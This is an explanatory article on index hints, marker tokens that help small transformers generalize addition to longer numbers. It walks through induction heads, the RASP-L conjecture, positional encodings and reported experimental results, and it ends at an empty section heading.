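# Index hints: position markers in training data for addition, copying and sorting

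## What are index hints, and what problem do they address?

With index hints, the addition 42 + 39 = 81 is written as a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. This example comes from *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024). The letter a stands before every tens digit and b before every ones digit, so digits of the same place value carry the same symbol. The letters show which digits go together without revealing the answer. A symbol used this way in any format is called a *marker*, and index hints are one format among several.

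Researchers use index hints with transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in most of this work, single characters) and repeatedly predicts the next token until the answer is complete. The hints appear in both the training and test problems, and the model has to write them in its answer along with the digits.

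Someone who can add ten-digit numbers on paper can add twenty-digit numbers too. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier experiments in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* and noted that small transformers that learn addition purely from examples mostly lack this ability. Success on problems longer than any in the training data is called *length generalization*. Researchers care about it as a proxy for whether the model has learned the right procedure, because a shortcut that fits short problems will usually fail on long ones.

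The usual score is *exact match*, the share of test problems for which the model's whole output is correct. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 37% on problems with 100-digit answers.

### Finding the digits and summing them

To add long numbers, a model has to find the digits that share a place value and sum them with the carry from the previous place. Zhou, Alon and colleagues explicitly separate these two abilities.

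Adding each pair of digits is equally hard however long the numbers are. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and training on quite short numbers can cover all of them.

Finding the matching digits is harder, because their distance from the answer digit depends on the length of the numbers. If both numbers have n digits, each character is one token, and the answer has no extra leading digit, the matching digit of the second number is n + 1 tokens back from the answer digit, and that of the first number is 2n + 2 tokens back. These distances are 3 and 6 in 42 + 39 = 81, 41 and 82 for 40-digit numbers, and 101 and 202 for 100-digit numbers. Training on numbers of up to 40 digits therefore never requires a model to use a matching digit 202 tokens back. The distances also change when the two numbers differ in length.

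Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in length generalization is finding the digits. This conclusion comes from analyzing the task, and only experiments can show whether trained networks fail for this reason.

### Lookup by content and lookup by position

*Attention* is the part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products to get a score. Tokens with higher scores get larger weights, and the mechanism outputs the weighted average of the values. A transformer has many of these mechanisms, called attention heads, in successive layers, and later layers work on the information that earlier layers have gathered.

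Attention computes queries and keys from the tokens themselves, so it is well suited to *content-based lookup*, which means finding an earlier token by what it is or by what stands next to it. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic, 2024) gives the example of a sentence whose next word is "him". To predict it, the model needs the earlier "He", regardless of its exact position.

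*Position-based lookup* finds a token by its place in the sequence. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If the model writes a running parity, one symbol per bit, then its third symbol depends on the third bit. The model can't find that bit by its content, because the string may contain dozens of 0s and dozens of 1s. They argue that attention is good at lookup by content but poor at lookup by position, and that pretraining on ordinary language reinforces the imbalance.

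In a plain addition problem, a digit's value doesn't show which place it occupies, so the model has to find the digits to add by their position. Index hints label each place with a letter that appears in both numbers and in the answer, so the model can find the digits by matching letters instead.

### The induction head

Transformers readily learn a mechanism for this kind of matching, called the *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers that work together to continue a repeated pattern. For example, in the sequence k 7 m 3 k, an induction head makes 7 the likely next token because 7 followed the earlier k. It works in three steps.

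1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the token directly before it and copies that token's identity forward. The 7 now carries the information "k came before me", and the 3 carries the same information about m.
2. In a later layer, a head at the final k compares k with what each earlier token carries. The 7 matches.
3. That head copies the 7 to the current place, which raises the probability of 7 as the next token.

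According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the mechanism needs two layers because the 7 and the final k share no information until the copying in step 1 connects them.

Step 1 is also a lookup by position, so the two kinds of lookup are not completely distinct. But its distance is always one token, and that distance occurs constantly in both short and long problems. Markers therefore replace a long, variable distance with a short, constant one, though the model still has to use position.

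Induction heads also work on meaningless symbols, which matters if the markers are arbitrary letters. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have some induction heads that copy token by token and others that copy whole words as units of meaning. The token-by-token heads were vital for copying nonsense. When the researchers disabled them, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. The study tested copying rather than arithmetic, so its findings apply to markers only by analogy.

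### Positions and distances that training never covered

A *positional encoding* is the part of a transformer that tells attention where tokens stand. In one large family of designs it enters as an extra term in the attention score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ + b(i, j)

Here i is the position of the current token, j is the position of an earlier one, q and k are the query and the key, and b is a number that depends on the two positions. The product of q and k matches tokens by content, and b can raise or lower the score for particular distances.

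Several designs are in use, and each has its own difficulty with length:

- Learned absolute encodings attach a trained vector to each position number, so a position beyond the longest training example has a vector that training never adjusted.
- Relative encodings, such as the term b(i, j) above, depend on how far apart two tokens are, and a longer problem brings in distances for which the model has had no practice.
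- A transformer in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones can also do without any encoding, because that restriction is enough for it to pick up some information about order.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues packed several unrelated problems into the model's input at once and shifted them along it at random, so that every position vector received training. They still expected difficulty with longer inputs, because a model that adds plain numbers has to calculate with positions, for example to find the middle of the prompt. Vectors that support this calculation on inputs of length 20 may not support it at length 50, and it is hard to construct vectors that work for every length. The researchers offer this as an intuition about the standard experimental setting and do not claim it is a fundamental limit of transformers.

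### Reversed format and scratchpads

Markers usually appear together with other changes to how the problem is written. The commonest is the *reversed format*, which deals with the carry.

The count of 200 cases above applies only if the carry is already known. In ordinary order, the model writes the leading digit first, before it has the carry. In 381 + 619 = 1000, an example from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the ones place and passes through all three places. Such a run of places is called a *carry chain*, and in ordinary order the model must work through the entire chain before it writes anything.

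The reversed format puts the least significant digit first, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes 24 + 93 = 18. Each step then needs only two digits and the carry from the previous step. Zhou, Alon and colleagues describe the format with all three numbers reversed, while Zhou, Bradley and colleagues reverse only the answer.

Neither way of reversing the numbers helps the model find the digits it has to add. If all the numbers are reversed, the distances from each answer digit to its matching digits are still n + 1 and 2n + 2. If only the answer is reversed, both distances grow by two with every digit the model writes.

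A *scratchpad* is a series of intermediate results that the model writes out before its final answer. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, but longer problems need more steps. Writing the steps down spreads the work over many tokens and lets the model use its earlier results. For the bits 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, the parity answer without a scratchpad is just 0. In the scratchpad that Ebrahimi and colleagues use as their baseline, the model writes the parity after each bit, 1 1 0 0 0 1 0, and the last symbol is the answer. Addition in reversed format gets part of this benefit without a separate scratchpad, because the digits already written help determine the next carry.

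A scratchpad may not solve the lookup problem. For example, to write the fifth parity symbol, the model still has to find the fifth bit.

### Four formats

Researchers used position markers before the name "index hints" existed. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, put powers of ten between the digits and called them position tokens. They reasoned that digits of the same significance appear at different positions in different problems, so a model has to count the digits to the right of each one to find its place value. With a power of ten beside each digit, the model can read the place value from the neighbouring token.

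In *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation*, Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022) used the idea in prompts for a large pretrained model. They labelled the ones digit A, the tens digit B and so on, and called these labels markup tokens. In a different task, they numbered repeated items in the output, so the output for the command "jump twice" is JUMP 1 JUMP 2.

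The name "index hints" comes from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, who chose the format so that a model could use induction heads instead of calculating with positions. The example in the table is from the conference version of their paper (2024), which uses > in place of the usual equals sign.

Ebrahimi and colleagues drew random words afresh for every problem and called them mnemonics. They applied these to both parity and addition.

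| Format | Introduced by | Plain version | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten (2021) | Nogueira and colleagues | 832 | 8 100 3 10 2, or 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 |
| Markup tokens in prompts (2022) | Bueno and colleagues | 780 + 2308 = 3088 | C 7 B 8 A 0 and D 2 C 3 B 0 A 8 give D 3 C 0 B 8 A 8 |
| Index hints (2023) | Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | 54 + 37 = 91 | a5b4 + a3b7 > a9b1 |
| Mnemonics (2024) | Ebrahimi and colleagues | bits 1 0 1, running parity 1 1 0 | river 1 lamp 0 stone 1 = river 1 lamp 1 stone 0 |

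The words in the last row are placeholders for whatever a random draw might produce.

The formats also differ in whether a symbol always marks the same place value. The token 10e2 always means hundreds, and in the 2022 prompts A always means ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues take a random run of consecutive symbols from an ordered set of 102 for each training problem, so the symbol for the ones digit varies from one problem to the next. Random words go further because they have no order.

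Later researchers have kept the name but changed the format. *The Imitation Game* (2025), which uses index hints as a baseline for another method, puts the letter after the digit, as in 3a6b1c+5a7b6c=9a3b7c. For decimals, it labels the places outward from the decimal point, with (-a), (-b), (-c) to the left and (a), (b) to the right. In 123.45 + 67.89, the 3 and the 7 both get (-a), although the 3 is the third digit of its number and the 7 is the second.

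## How does a transformer use matching markers to add two numbers?

Matching hints only helps the model find the digits to add. The model also has to keep track of the carry, write hints into the answer and stop at the right place. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote a complete procedure for this in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. They also proposed that transformers tend to generalize to longer problems when the task has a short RASP-L program.

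### RASP-L

RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. To generate an answer, one appends the last token of the output to the input and runs the program again.

RASP has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, such as adding 1 to every number. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions. It applies a test such as "is equal to" to every pair of positions, and each position then receives the average of the values it selected. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a position selects the first two, it receives 15. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Select-aggregate operations roughly correspond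 to attention heads, and elementwise operations to the layers that process each token on its own.

RASP is too permissive as a guide to what transformers learn. To reverse a sequence, for instance, a RASP program has position i fetch the token at position length − i − 1. A transformer can represent this kind of arithmetic on positions, but it may need different weights for each input length. RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable") excludes such operations. Its main rules are:

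- A program is a fixed list of steps without loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each basic line fits into at most one layer.
- Each position can use only itself and earlier positions.
- Ordinary values are 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127. A function of one such value has only 256 possible inputs, so a network can simply memorize it.
- Position numbers, or indices, are a separate type. A program can compare two indices or move to the next or previous one. It can't add two indices, halve one or convert one into an ordinary number.

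Similar restrictions apply to counts, such as the number of earlier tokens that pass a test. Without them, a program could count all the tokens so far and get the current token's position as an ordinary number.

RASP-L includes a library of functions. The most important one here, induct, imitates an induction head. It finds the first occurrence of a given symbol and returns the token after it.

### The conjecture

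Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer problems if it has learned its training problems almost perfectly and three conditions hold:

1. **Realizability.** A single transformer, with one setting of its weights, can represent the correct rule for the next token at every input length.
2. **Simplicity.** RASP-L can express this rule.
3. **Diversity.** The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits the training problems but fails on others.

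Writing a RASP-L program for a task shows that the task is realizable, so in practice the work is to find that program and choose the data.

The conjecture grew out of a simple model of learning, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a small transformer to report whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were 1 in every training example, so the transformer could have learned to ignore them. It nevertheless scored 100% on test strings that had at most one 0, always among those five bits. One line of RASP-L solves the task by searching for a 0 anywhere in the string, whereas a program that ignored the last five bits would need extra instructions.

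They call the conjecture "primarily phenomenological". It predicts which tasks a model will generalize on, but does not imply that the trained weights resemble the program. To study whether they do, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small trained transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

Some of RASP-L's rules were based on the same failures that the conjecture is meant to explain. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues excluded index arithmetic from the language because they observed that transformers often learn it in a way that doesn't extend to longer inputs. Plain addition appears to need index arithmetic, so models' failure to generalize on it is weak support for the conjecture. A better test is to redesign a task so that it has a short program, as index hints do, and see whether the model then generalizes.

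Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, pointed out that the conjecture had no formal proof. RASP-L was not fully formalized, so it was largely unclear how to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. The group, which included Zhou, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner with room for n tokens. This learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one that nearly minimizes a particular measure of complexity.

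The theorem covers tasks that a transformer-like model can solve at every length with limited use of position. For example, its attention may favour particular distances, but only up to a fixed limit. For such tasks, the learner handles all inputs up to length n correctly once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, and ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimize this measure of complexity.

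That work used a related language called C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes this framework as the most predictive account so far of when transformers generalize to longer inputs. But it cites a proof that, for C-RASP in general, no method can compute what training length is enough. For two restricted versions of the language, it derives a bound on the training data that grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program. This fits the idea that shorter programs are easier to learn, at least in theory.

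Researchers also disagree about whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialized transformer probably mixes many computations chaotically until it finds one that improves its performance. Training may therefore never find a short program, even if one exists. The paper's theory also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of a whole string, which has no short RASP-L program.

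### Why the usual method breaks the rules

Suppose the input lists the digits of two numbers of equal length, one after the other, so that 57 and 48 become 5 7 4 8. A conventional program finds where the second number begins by halving the length of the input. It then loops over the places from right to left. At place i, it adds the digits at positions i and (half the length + i) to the carry, then passes any new carry to the left.

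RASP-L allows almost none of this. A program cannot halve an index, add two indices or look up a digit at a computed index. It also cannot loop, and when numbers are written in the ordinary order, the carry moves from right to left while the digits are written from left to right.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues consider the index operations the most serious of these obstacles. A plus sign between the numbers would mark the middle and remove the need for halving, but a model using the same method would still have to add i to the position of the plus sign.

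This shows only that the usual method is not a RASP-L program, and a cleverer method might be one. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists addition, parity and copying as tasks with no known RASP-L program.

### The program for hinted addition

The program of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues puts index hints in both numbers and writes the answer in reverse. Both numbers start with a zero to leave room for a final carry, and the shorter one gets extra zeros until the lengths match. For 57 + 48, the prompt is a0b5c7+a0b4c8=.

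Inside the program, the hints are numbers too. In this example a is −100, b is −101 and c is −102. Digits are never negative, so the program can tell them from hints by their value. It produces one token each time it runs, as follows:

1. **Pair the digits.** For each digit of the second number, the program takes the hint in front of it and finds the first occurrence of that hint, which is in the first number. It reads the digit after that hint and adds the two digits. The result, from 0 to 18, is the *pair sum*, and the program stores it beside the hint in the second number.
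2. **Fetch the pair sum.** If the last token written is a hint, the next token must be a digit. The program finds the same hint in the second number and reads the pair sum beside it.
3. **Decide the carry.** The program looks at the digit it wrote for the previous place, which is one token back, and at the hint for that place, which is two tokens back. It uses that hint to fetch the previous pair sum.
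4. **Write the digit.** It adds the carry to the current pair sum and keeps the last digit of the result.
5. **Write the next hint.** If the last token is a digit, the next token must be a hint. The program adds 1 to the hint in front of that digit, so c leads to b. Right after the equals sign there is no earlier hint in the answer, so it copies the hint that stands two tokens before the equals sign.
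6. **Stop.** If the next hint would go past a, the program writes an end symbol instead.

A RASP-L program can't branch, so this one computes every candidate output (a digit, a hint and the end symbol) each time it runs, then picks the right one.

Apart from matching hints, the program only ever moves by one or two tokens, however long the numbers are.

### The carry rule

The program adds a carry to the current place in either of two cases:

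- the previous pair sum is greater than 9
- the previous pair sum is exactly 9 and the digit just written is 0

To see why this works, let s be the previous pair sum and c the carry into that place, either 0 or 1. The place produces a carry if s + c is at least 10. This always happens when s is 10 or more, and never when s is 8 or less, because then s + c is at most 9.

The incoming carry therefore matters only if s is 9, and in that case it can be read from the written digit, which is 9 without a carry and 0 with one, since the carry brings the total to 10.

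Zhou, Bradley and colleagues use this to explain why hinted addition has a RASP-L program but parity without a scratchpad does not. Both tasks involve a quantity that changes at each step. In addition, the digits already written reveal that quantity, but a model that outputs only the final parity has no written record of the running parity.

### 57 + 48, token by token

The pair sums are 0 for a, 5 + 4 = 9 for b and 7 + 8 = 15 for c. Starting from the equals sign, the program writes the answer like this:

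| Last token | How the program gets the next token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| = | The hint two tokens before the equals sign is c. | c |
| c | The pair sum is 15. No digit has come before, so there is no carry. | 5 |
| 5 | The hint in front of the 5 is c, and b follows c. | b |
| b | The pair sum is 9. The previous pair sum was 15, which is greater than 9, so there is a carry, and 9 + 1 = 10. | 0 |
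| 0 | The hint in front of the 0 is b, and a follows b. | a |
| a | The pair sum is 0. The previous pair sum was 9 and the digit just written is 0, so there is a carry. | 1 |
| 1 | The hint in front of the 1 is a, which is the last one. | end symbol |

The answer is c5b0a1, which is 105 written backwards.

For 57 + 42, the pair sums are 0, 9 and 9. The program writes 9 for c, and because that digit is not 0, b gets no carry. It then writes 9 for b and 0 for a, which gives c9b9a0, or 99.

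### Why the order of the hints matters

The model has to write the hints in the right order as well as match them. Any set of distinct symbols would be enough for matching alone, but after the digit for c the model must write b, because a wrong hint would make it fetch the wrong pair sum.

The program can find the next hint by adding 1, because the hints are consecutive integers. A trained model receives them as separate tokens and has to learn their order. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues encouraged this by labeling each problem with a random run of consecutive symbols from a longer ordered list. They compare this to their training for a counting task, in which the model receives two endpoints, such as 2 and 5, and outputs 2 3 4 5.

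Random runs also change the stopping rule. The published program always uses −100 for the leading place, so it can stop at a fixed value. With random runs, the leading hint differs between problems, so a model would have to read it from the prompt.

A program could also find the next hint from the prompt, which already shows the hints in order. In a0b5c7, b stands two tokens before c, so the program could look up c and step back two tokens, which RASP-L allows. The random words used by Ebrahimi and colleagues have no order of their own, so a model would have to use the prompt in a similar way.

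The number of hints also limits the length of the numbers being added. If hints start at −100 and count down, a strict 8-bit range ends after 29 of them. A different numbering would allow more, but with any finite set of hints, hinted addition works only for lengths up to the size of that set, not for every length.

### Why the answer is reversed

Lee and colleagues had already argued in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) that reversing the answer gives the model a simpler function to learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues illustrated this difference in difficulty by comparing the lengths of two RASP-L programs.

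Hints work in either order, and there is a RASP-L program for forward addition. It pairs the digits in the same way but needs a much longer method for the carry. In 57 + 48, it has to write the hundreds digit first, where the pair sum is 0, as it is in many problems whose answer has no hundreds digit. To choose between 0 and 1, the program must work out that the 15 in the ones place produces a carry and that the 9 in the tens place passes it on.

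RASP-L has no loops, so the program can't follow a carry from place to place. For each pair sum, it counts how many sums from the left up to and including that one are not 9. For the pair sums 0, 9 and 15, the counts are 1, 1 and 2. A 9 doesn't raise the count, so it has the same count as the nearest sum to its left that isn't 9, which is where a carry passing through the 9 would end up.

The 15 produces a carry and has count 2. Its carry therefore ends at the first place with count 1, which is the hundreds place, and the program writes 1 there. The hundreds place has a pair sum of 0 but its digit is 1, so it must have received a carry from the tens place. The pair sum there is 9, which produces a carry only if it receives one, so the program adds 1 to the 9 and writes 0. The ones place receives no carry, so the last digit is 5.

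Computing the carry takes three lines in the reversed program and ten in the forward one, and several of those ten call library functions that contain further steps. According to the conjecture, this longer program should make forward addition harder to learn, and measured accuracy on long carry chains does differ between the two orders.

Forward addition also makes the diversity condition harder to meet. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so in random numbers about one place in ten passes along any carry it receives. A program that checked only the next three places to the right could determine the carry in all but about one case in a thousand. This shortcut would fit nearly all the training data but fail on longer carry chains.

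Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also trained models on problems with balanced carries, so that such shortcuts would fail during training. They chose a carry chain length uniformly at random, from 0 to the length of the number, and then drew two numbers that contained a chain of that length.

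## How much do markers improve addition beyond the training length?

In 2023, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small transformers with index hints on numbers of slightly more than 40 digits, and most of these models could add 50-digit numbers. In 2024, Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined hints with a different positional encoding and extended addition from 40 digits in training to 100, though only in their best training runs. Without hints, neither group's models could add numbers much longer than those in training.

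### From 40 digits to 50

The 2023 models had six layers with eight attention heads each. They started from random weights and read each character as a separate token. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues generated new random sums at every training step, so there was no fixed set of problems to memorize. They drew the length of each number uniformly from 1 to the training length and put zeros in front of the shorter number. The positional encoding was a vector for each position, learned from packed and shifted problems.

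The researchers repeated the experiment with different training lengths and tested on 50-digit numbers. They ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights.

On plain addition, exact-match accuracy was no better than chance once the test problems were five or more tokens longer than the training problems. For a 50-digit sum, chance accuracy is practically zero.

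With hints, the models generalized well to random 50-digit sums, whether they wrote the answer in ordinary or reversed order. The group plotted these results without listing percentages.

Switching to rotary positional encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, made hinted addition generalize less well. Even with hints, a model uses position to find the token next to a match, and it may also learn patterns in training that depend on position and fail on longer inputs.

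### Long carry chains

Random sums are easy in one respect, because they rarely contain long carry chains. A carry passes through the next four places only about once in 10,000 cases.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore built a second test from sums with the longest carry chain possible for their length, such as 381 + 619. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁹ random pairs of 50-digit numbers would have such a chain.

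The results with hints were as follows:

| Training sums | 50-digit test sums | Answer in ordinary order | Answer in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Strong generalization | Strong generalization |
| Random | Longest carry chains | No generalization | Perfect in most runs with training lengths above 40 |
| Balanced carry lengths | Longest carry chains | Strong generalization | Strong generalization |

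In ordinary order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 381 + 619 is 1000, but 381 + 618 is 0999, written with a leading zero. In the 50-digit test, those last digits are 50 places away, so a model that checks only a few places for a carry gets the first digit wrong.

In reversed order, the model needs only the previous place to work out the carry, however long the chain is.

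Both orders had the same hints, so the hints can't explain the difference between them. The models that wrote in ordinary order could evidently find the right digits, since they managed random sums of the same length, but they had not learned to follow a long carry. Training on balanced carry lengths fixed this, even though the carry chains in the test were still longer than any in training.

In runs with a training length of 45, exact match also rose faster during training when the answer was reversed than when it was in the ordinary order. This fits the RASP-L conjecture, since the program for reversed addition is much shorter.

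A model can thus score well on random sums, like those in the 2024 study, and still have a faulty procedure for carries.

### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a transformer of about the same shape, with six layers and 25 million parameters, on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits. They tested it on 1,000 sums of each length. The two numbers in a sum always had the same length. All numbers were in reversed format, with an extra zero to leave room for a final carry.

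The hints for each problem were a random run of consecutive symbols from the set of 102. If the extra zero gets a hint too, as in the 2023 format, a 40-digit sum needs 41 symbols, and its run can start at any of 62 points in the set. The training data therefore includes all 102 symbols, although no single problem contains more than 41. A 100-digit sum needs 101 symbols, so 100 digits is about the longest sum this set can label.

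Hints also make the text twice as long. With one token per character or hint, a complete 100-digit problem takes 608 tokens, compared with 248 for the longest training problem. Even if the model can find every digit by its hint, it still has to process much longer inputs than it saw in training.

The positional encoding was designed for this. The recipe used FIRE, a relative encoding that adds the following term to the attention score:

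b(i, j) = f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1) )

As before, i is the current position and j is the earlier one. The numbers c and L are learned, and f is a small neural network. The numerator grows with the distance between the two tokens, and the denominator grows with the current position once that exceeds L. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so f never receives an input outside that range, even on longer problems. The researchers themselves chose FIRE because they considered it more expressive than other encodings.

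Training also used *randomized positions*, which number the tokens with random gaps. Five tokens in a row might get the numbers 4, 19, 20, 57 and 88 instead of 1 to 5. The numbers come from a range larger than any test problem needs, so the model has already been trained on large positions and distances before the test.

In the best of ten runs, this recipe got more than 98% of 100-digit sums completely right.

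The group compared FIRE with rotary encoding, no position encoding, and KerpleLog, which lowers the attention score as the logarithm of the distance grows. All four were trained with hints and reversed numbers. Even in the best of ten runs, the three alternatives visibly lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. Their models often failed to identify where the addition started or ended and stopped writing too early, systematic errors that the FIRE models did not make.

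The effects of other parts of the recipe also depended on the encoding. Randomized positions helped FIRE a lot but made KerpleLog much worse. Random spaces between the digits, another technique meant to keep models from relying on exact positions, slightly helped rotary encoding and KerpleLog but harmed FIRE and the models without an encoding. The researchers therefore chose settings separately for each encoding.

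The direction of attention also mattered. In preliminary experiments, Zhou, Alon and colleagues let prompt tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. These models consistently failed on sums longer than those in training, even with hints.

Writing the numbers in ordinary order reduced accuracy on long sums with every encoding. FIRE was still the best, doing about as well as rotary encoding did in reversed order. Its accuracy fell beyond 60 digits, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of passing on carries.

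In the reversed format, errors were about equally common with and without a carry. The researchers concluded that carries are not a major obstacle to length generalization. That conclusion is reasonable for random sums in reversed format, and it doesn't conflict with the 2023 finding about the longest carry chains, which came from models writing digits in ordinary order.

### The same models without hints

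Zhou, Alon and colleagues also trained models on reversed numbers without hints. With each of the four encodings, even the best run failed beyond the training length, which is stronger evidence than a single failed run would be.

With a training length of 40, the models also had trouble inside the training range, to a degree that depended on the encoding:

- With FIRE or no encoding, accuracy on 40-digit sums was poor, and this happened with every seed.
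- With rotary encoding or KerpleLog, accuracy within the range was moderate, but it fell on longer sums.

Without hints, a FIRE model doesn't properly learn even the 40-digit addition it was trained on, so its failure at 100 digits is little evidence about length generalization. Hints made the training task itself learnable for FIRE, and the model trained with them extends addition to 100 digits. Rotary encoding and KerpleLog are a better test of generalization, because their models had at least partly learned the training task before they failed on longer sums.

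With a training length of 10 and no hints, models with FIRE or no positional encoding did reasonably well on sums of up to 10 digits but didn't generalize to longer ones. On 11-digit sums, they often added digits next to the correct ones, which suggests that they had trouble finding the right digits.

In the 2024 comparison, both sets of models used reversed numbers and differed only in the hints. The 2023 study separates the effects of hints and reversal less clearly, because its unhinted baseline was plain addition.

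### Training length and model size

The distance that hinted models could generalize increased sharply with the training length. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained separate FIRE models on sums of up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 digits:

| Training length | Number of training sums | Generalizes to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits | 1.25 |
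| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The shorter ranges had more training sums. Multiplying the number of sums by their average length gives between 615 and 660 million digit places for each range, so the models trained on short numbers had about as many examples of digits to add as the others. The researchers tested nothing beyond 100 digits, so the last ratio might be higher with a longer test and more hint symbols.

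At a training length of 10, even the hinted models didn't generalize at all. A 10-digit sum already contains everything the matching procedure needs, including hints to copy, digits to add and carries to pass on. If hints removed the only obstacle, we would expect at least some improvement at 11 or 12 digits.

The diversity condition of the RASP-L conjecture may explain this, because more shortcuts work when the training numbers are short. A model might partly rely on a digit's distance from the equals sign, which works for every length in training but fails on longer numbers. The experiments don't show that this happened, but the 2023 results also depended on training length. On sums with the longest carry chains, most of the reversed-order runs reached 50 digits only with training lengths above 40.

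Larger models didn't reliably do better. Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared their 25-million-parameter model with a 268-million-parameter one. The larger model was slightly better at training lengths of 10 and 20. At 30 and 40, it was better with rotary encoding and KerpleLog but worse with FIRE and with no positional encoding.

A 5-million-parameter model with FIRE got 80% of 100-digit sums right after training on up to 40 digits, which was better than the 268-million-parameter model. A 2-million-parameter model with FIRE did worse on long sums, perhaps because it was too small, but it beat the 5- and 25-million-parameter models when the training length was 10.

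These figures come from the best of five runs for each size. Runs differed widely, so another five could easily change the ranking of the sizes. The safest reading is that a model ten times larger gave no clear advantage and a few million parameters can be enough.

### What "best of ten" leaves out

The 98% figure comes from one run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. All ten had almost no training error after 10,000 steps and were perfect on sums within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. At 100 digits, two had accuracy near zero.

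The order of the training data also mattered. The researchers trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders. The results often changed with the order, even when the starting weights were the same. But some sets of starting weights did well with nearly every order, and the researchers compare these to lucky lottery tickets.

Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run, so the result depends on when training stops. It generally increased over time with FIRE but was more erratic with the other encodings, where it sometimes jumped while accuracy within the training range stayed the same.

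Taking the best of several runs can make an unreliable method look reliable. If only one run in five succeeds, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even if only one run in ten succeeds, the chance is about 65%. A best-of-ten score near 100% therefore shows that training can produce a model that adds 100-digit numbers, but not how often it does.

Choosing the run that generalizes best also requires testing the models on long sums, because they all look equally good on training lengths. This is easy for addition, where a computer can produce any number of correct answers. It would be harder for tasks where long examples with known answers are scarce, which is where length generalization would be most useful.

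Exact match exaggerates some of the differences. For 100-digit sums, 98% accuracy corresponds to about one wrong digit in 5,000, and 80% to about one in 450, if errors are independent. Excluding the two runs with near-zero accuracy, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. So a run at 80% has probably learned much the same procedure as the best run and executes it a little less accurately.

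This can't explain the runs near zero. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which examined how models with different seeds perform on longer inputs, provides separate evidence that successes and failures form distinct groups. On an addition task, the models' exact-match scores formed two clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with continuous measures, such as the lowest probability that a model gave to any token of the answer. If hinted addition follows the same pattern, the share of runs that succeed would be the most informative figure, since an average would describe hardly any run.

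Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried two kinds of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, but neither made generalization reliable. Moderate weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, made success slightly more likely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't help at low rates and did serious harm at a rate of 0.2.

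Best-of-ten scores also affect comparisons with earlier work. The researchers report an extension to 2.5 times the training length, compared with 1.5 times for the 2023 method and 1.0 to 1.125 times for three other methods. The first two figures are both from the best of ten trials, so comparing them is fair in this respect. The researchers copied the figures for the other three methods from the original papers.

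Later papers may omit that this result comes from the best of ten runs. For example, a comparison table in *Position as Probability* (2025) lists it only as 99% at 100 digits.

### Other results on long addition

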